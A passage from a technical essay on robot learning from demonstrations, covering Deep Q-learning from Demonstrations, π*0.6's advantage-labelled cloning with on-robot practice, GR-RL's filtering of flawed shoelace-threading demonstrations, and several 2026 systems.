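Taylor and colleagues also deliberately made one of their teachers worse, by running the game about five times too fast or by forbidding passes to the further teammate. The teacher's episodes shrank from 10.5 seconds to 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, respectively. Learners given these demonstrations began 2.4 and 1.3 seconds below a learner with no demonstrations, whereas the same teacher's normal play had given a 3.4-second advantage. All three learners finished at about 16 seconds, with no significant difference between them. Even the handicapped demonstrations improved total reward over training. The study had only three teachers, but its results agree with Smart and Kaelbling's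 finding that bad demonstrations harm initial performance more than final performance.

Neural networks made this harder, because a network gives every action a value, including actions that nobody has tried. Suppose it gives an untried action a value of 5 when nothing in the task is worth more than 1. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over actions, so it uses that 5, and further training spreads the error to earlier states. The learner can't correct the error because it trains only on the log and can't try the action.

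Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, addressed this by training the network to reduce four errors at once:

$$J(Q) = J_{DQ}(Q) + \lambda_1 J_n(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

$J_{DQ}$ is the ordinary Q-learning error over one step. $J_n$ is the same error over ten steps, which carries the result of a demonstration back to earlier states more quickly. $J_{L2}$ discourages large network weights, so that the network doesn't simply memorise a small set of demonstrations. The remaining term deals with the untried actions:

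$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The error is zero only if the value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every alternative. Training on this term alone would produce an imitator whose values had no consistent relation to future rewards, so reinforcement learning could not build on them.

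The network trains on the demonstrations first and then starts to play. It keeps the demonstrations permanently and mixes them with its own experience, but applies $J_E$ only to the demonstrations. It samples transitions more often when its predictions for them are poor, which automatically adjusts the share of demonstrations in the training data.

Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games, with between 3 and 12 human games for each. In the first million steps, it beat a similar algorithm that used no demonstrations on 41 of the 42, and the other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The method beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game. Removing either $J_E$ or $J_n$ made the results worse in tests on two games.

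$J_E$ solves the problem of untried actions by again assuming that the demonstrator acts well. If *d* is 0 in the two-route example, the correct values are −2 for the short route and −4 for the long one. At those values, $J_E$ is 2.8 for each of the eight long runs, so training keeps pushing the long route's value up and the short route's down, while the learner's own experience pushes them the other way. The method can outperform its demonstrator, as it did in the 14 games, even though one of its training terms opposes this.

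### Robots that clone and then practise

Developers now usually start a robot policy as a clone, training a vision-language-action model to imitate a large collection of teleoperated recordings, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its first training stage used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and several kinds of robot.

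The team then improves the model in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how long the task will take to finish from any point. Each step has a reward of −1, and failure carries a large penalty.
3. The team uses these predictions to label every recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on all the data, with the labels as an extra input.
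4. At work, the robot always gets the "better" label, and so produces the kind of action that went with it.

The label depends on the action's advantage, which compares what followed with what the second network expected:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\right] - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If rewards count only moves, the ten runs in the two-route example have an average value of −3.6. The long route has an advantage of −0.4 and the short route +1.6. With a threshold of zero, the eight long runs get the "worse" label and the two short ones the "better" label. Plain cloning takes the short route 20% of the time, but a policy trained on the labelled runs takes it every time when it gets the "better" label.

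Poor demonstrations therefore stay in the training data. The policy can still learn from them how to move, while the label keeps it from reproducing their mistakes. But Amin and colleagues trust the operator when they fine-tune the model on demonstrations of a particular task, labelling every action "better". They do the same with every human correction, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well. They also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as speed, so they rely on the robot's own attempts for those.

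| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% success, with 50% more items per hour after two rounds |
| Folding button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than twice as many per hour, with about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% success and more than twice as many per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 seconds | About 90% success at folding and labelling, and twice as many per hour |
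| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success |

The baseline in each row is an earlier version of the model that had not yet practised on the robot. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot learned from 300 attempts per round with no human corrections, so practice alone can improve a clone. On that task, two established reinforcement learning methods did much worse with the same data.

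Boxes took more work, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. Boxes per hour fell after one round before doubling after two. The success rate rose in both rounds, so the initial fall, though it resembles the handover dip, came from the robot becoming slower as it became more reliable.

The policy doesn't change during a round. Updating it after each action would be difficult with such a large model because, according to *Physical AI*, the usual online methods often need many samples and can be unstable. Working in rounds also lets engineers test each new policy on the robot before collecting more data with it.

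### Throwing the bad parts away

*GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance's research group Seed, starts by rejecting the assumption that demonstrations are optimal. The robot has to thread a shoelace through the eyelets of a shoe with millimetre accuracy. Even experienced operators hesitate, miss and try again when demonstrating this.

The developers marked the moments in successful recordings where the operator had to retry. They cut each recording off at those points and treated the shortened versions as failures. They then trained a network on successes and failures to estimate how close the robot was to finishing at every moment. They removed the fragments where this estimate dropped sharply and trained a policy to imitate the rest.

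Cloning all the data gave a success rate of 45.7%. Cloning only the filtered data raised it to 61.6%, and adding mirror-image copies of the recordings raised it to 72.7%. Reinforcement learning on the robot then raised it to 83.3%. The largest single gain came from filtering the data, before any reinforcement learning.

Random wrist movements almost never get a lace through a hole, so the robot had to practise carefully. The policy generates each movement from random numbers, and the developers trained a small network to choose better numbers. This keeps the robot's experiments close to movements it has already learned. The success rate fell in the first few rounds of practice, which the developers attribute to the change from learning from recorded data to learning from the robot's own experience. The running average later passed 90%, but it covered only 24 attempts at a time, so the 83.3%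 from the final evaluation is the better figure.

This last stage used no teleoperated recordings. The recordings were a good source for the first policy, but they were misleading evidence of how the robot would respond to commands. On the working robot, software smooths the policy's commands, so the same command can have a different result from the one in the recordings.

A filter based on progress can keep useful actions that rules about speed or path length might reject. In one recording, the operator put the lace down to get a better grip, which looks like a step backwards. The network's estimate went up, because a better grip makes success more likely. The estimate from a simpler network, trained to predict what fraction of the recording had passed, hardly changed.

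Nobody has compared filtering and labelling on the same task with the same robot. In the closest comparison, Amin and colleagues tested a method that gives poor data much less weight. The resulting policy folded clothes with a reasonable success rate, but much more slowly than the policy trained on labelled data. Filtering may still be better when bad fragments are so common that they would dominate what the policy learns.

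### Systems announced in 2026

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a steerable generalist model that succeeds π\*0.6. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company reported that π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had seen no demonstration of folding on them. The need to transfer skills between machines used to be an argument for inferring goals instead of copying actions, and this result weakens it somewhat.

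Developers can now rent a starting policy. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets them upload their own recordings, fine-tune one of the company's latest models and run it on their robots. For many new projects, the practical question is how much data they need to adapt someone else's cloned policy.

Developers disagree about where the practice should take place. Amin and colleagues want to move from rounds to continuous updates, and *VLA-Precision* (2026) applies online reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models on real robots. Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, expects most of the practice to happen in simulation. He argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will follow language models, with large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulators built from real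 scenes.

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports a step in that direction. Skild trains its base model, S1, on videos of people, recordings from sensor gloves, simulation and teleoperation. It then had a policy learn football in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. For the first few simulated months the policy could barely walk, and later it learned to get up after a fall. Games suit this method unusually well because, unlike a task such as folding a shirt, they provide a reward through the score and a stronger opponent each time the policy improves.

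Skild adds self-play on the grounds that models trained on human data can't exceed human ability. That is roughly right for cloning, although random errors can partly average out, as the jerky movements did in the Maniformer team's tests.

### What these robots never estimate

π\*0.6 and GR-RL both clone the operator's actions. They then improve on them with a definition of success that the developers chose. Neither infers what the operator wanted, what the operator believed about the robot, or how reliably the operator chose. Each does learn to estimate value, but the value measures progress towards the developers' goal.

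This avoids most of the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody has to choose a β or decide whether a detour was a preference or a mistake. The robot doesn't need a transition model for shoelaces and cardboard, which would be very hard to get right. But people have to judge the attempts and put everything back in place, and for boxes there were 960 attempts per round.

Cloning followed by practice can also remove behaviour the operator cared about. Suppose an operator slows down whenever someone is standing near the robot. With a reward of −1 per step, slow movements tend to get the "worse" label. Practice will gradually remove the caution unless the people marking the attempts count rushing past somebody as a failure. An observer that inferred rewards might have treated the slowness as a sign of danger, as in Hanslope and Aitchison's work on careful experts. Much depends on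 how success is defined. In the collar test, the robot learned to keep the collar facing up once people counted anything else as a failure.

Reinforcement learning also makes the policy worse at predicting what the operator will do, because it removes the operator's habits. A robot that has to work beside the operator should therefore keep a copy of the original cloned policy.

Developers could combine cloning with some inference about the operator. If the robot learns in practice to cross a cell that the operator avoided in eight runs out of ten, either the robot has found an improvement or the reward has left something out. The developers can't tell which from the robot's success rate, but they can ask the operator before deploying the robot.
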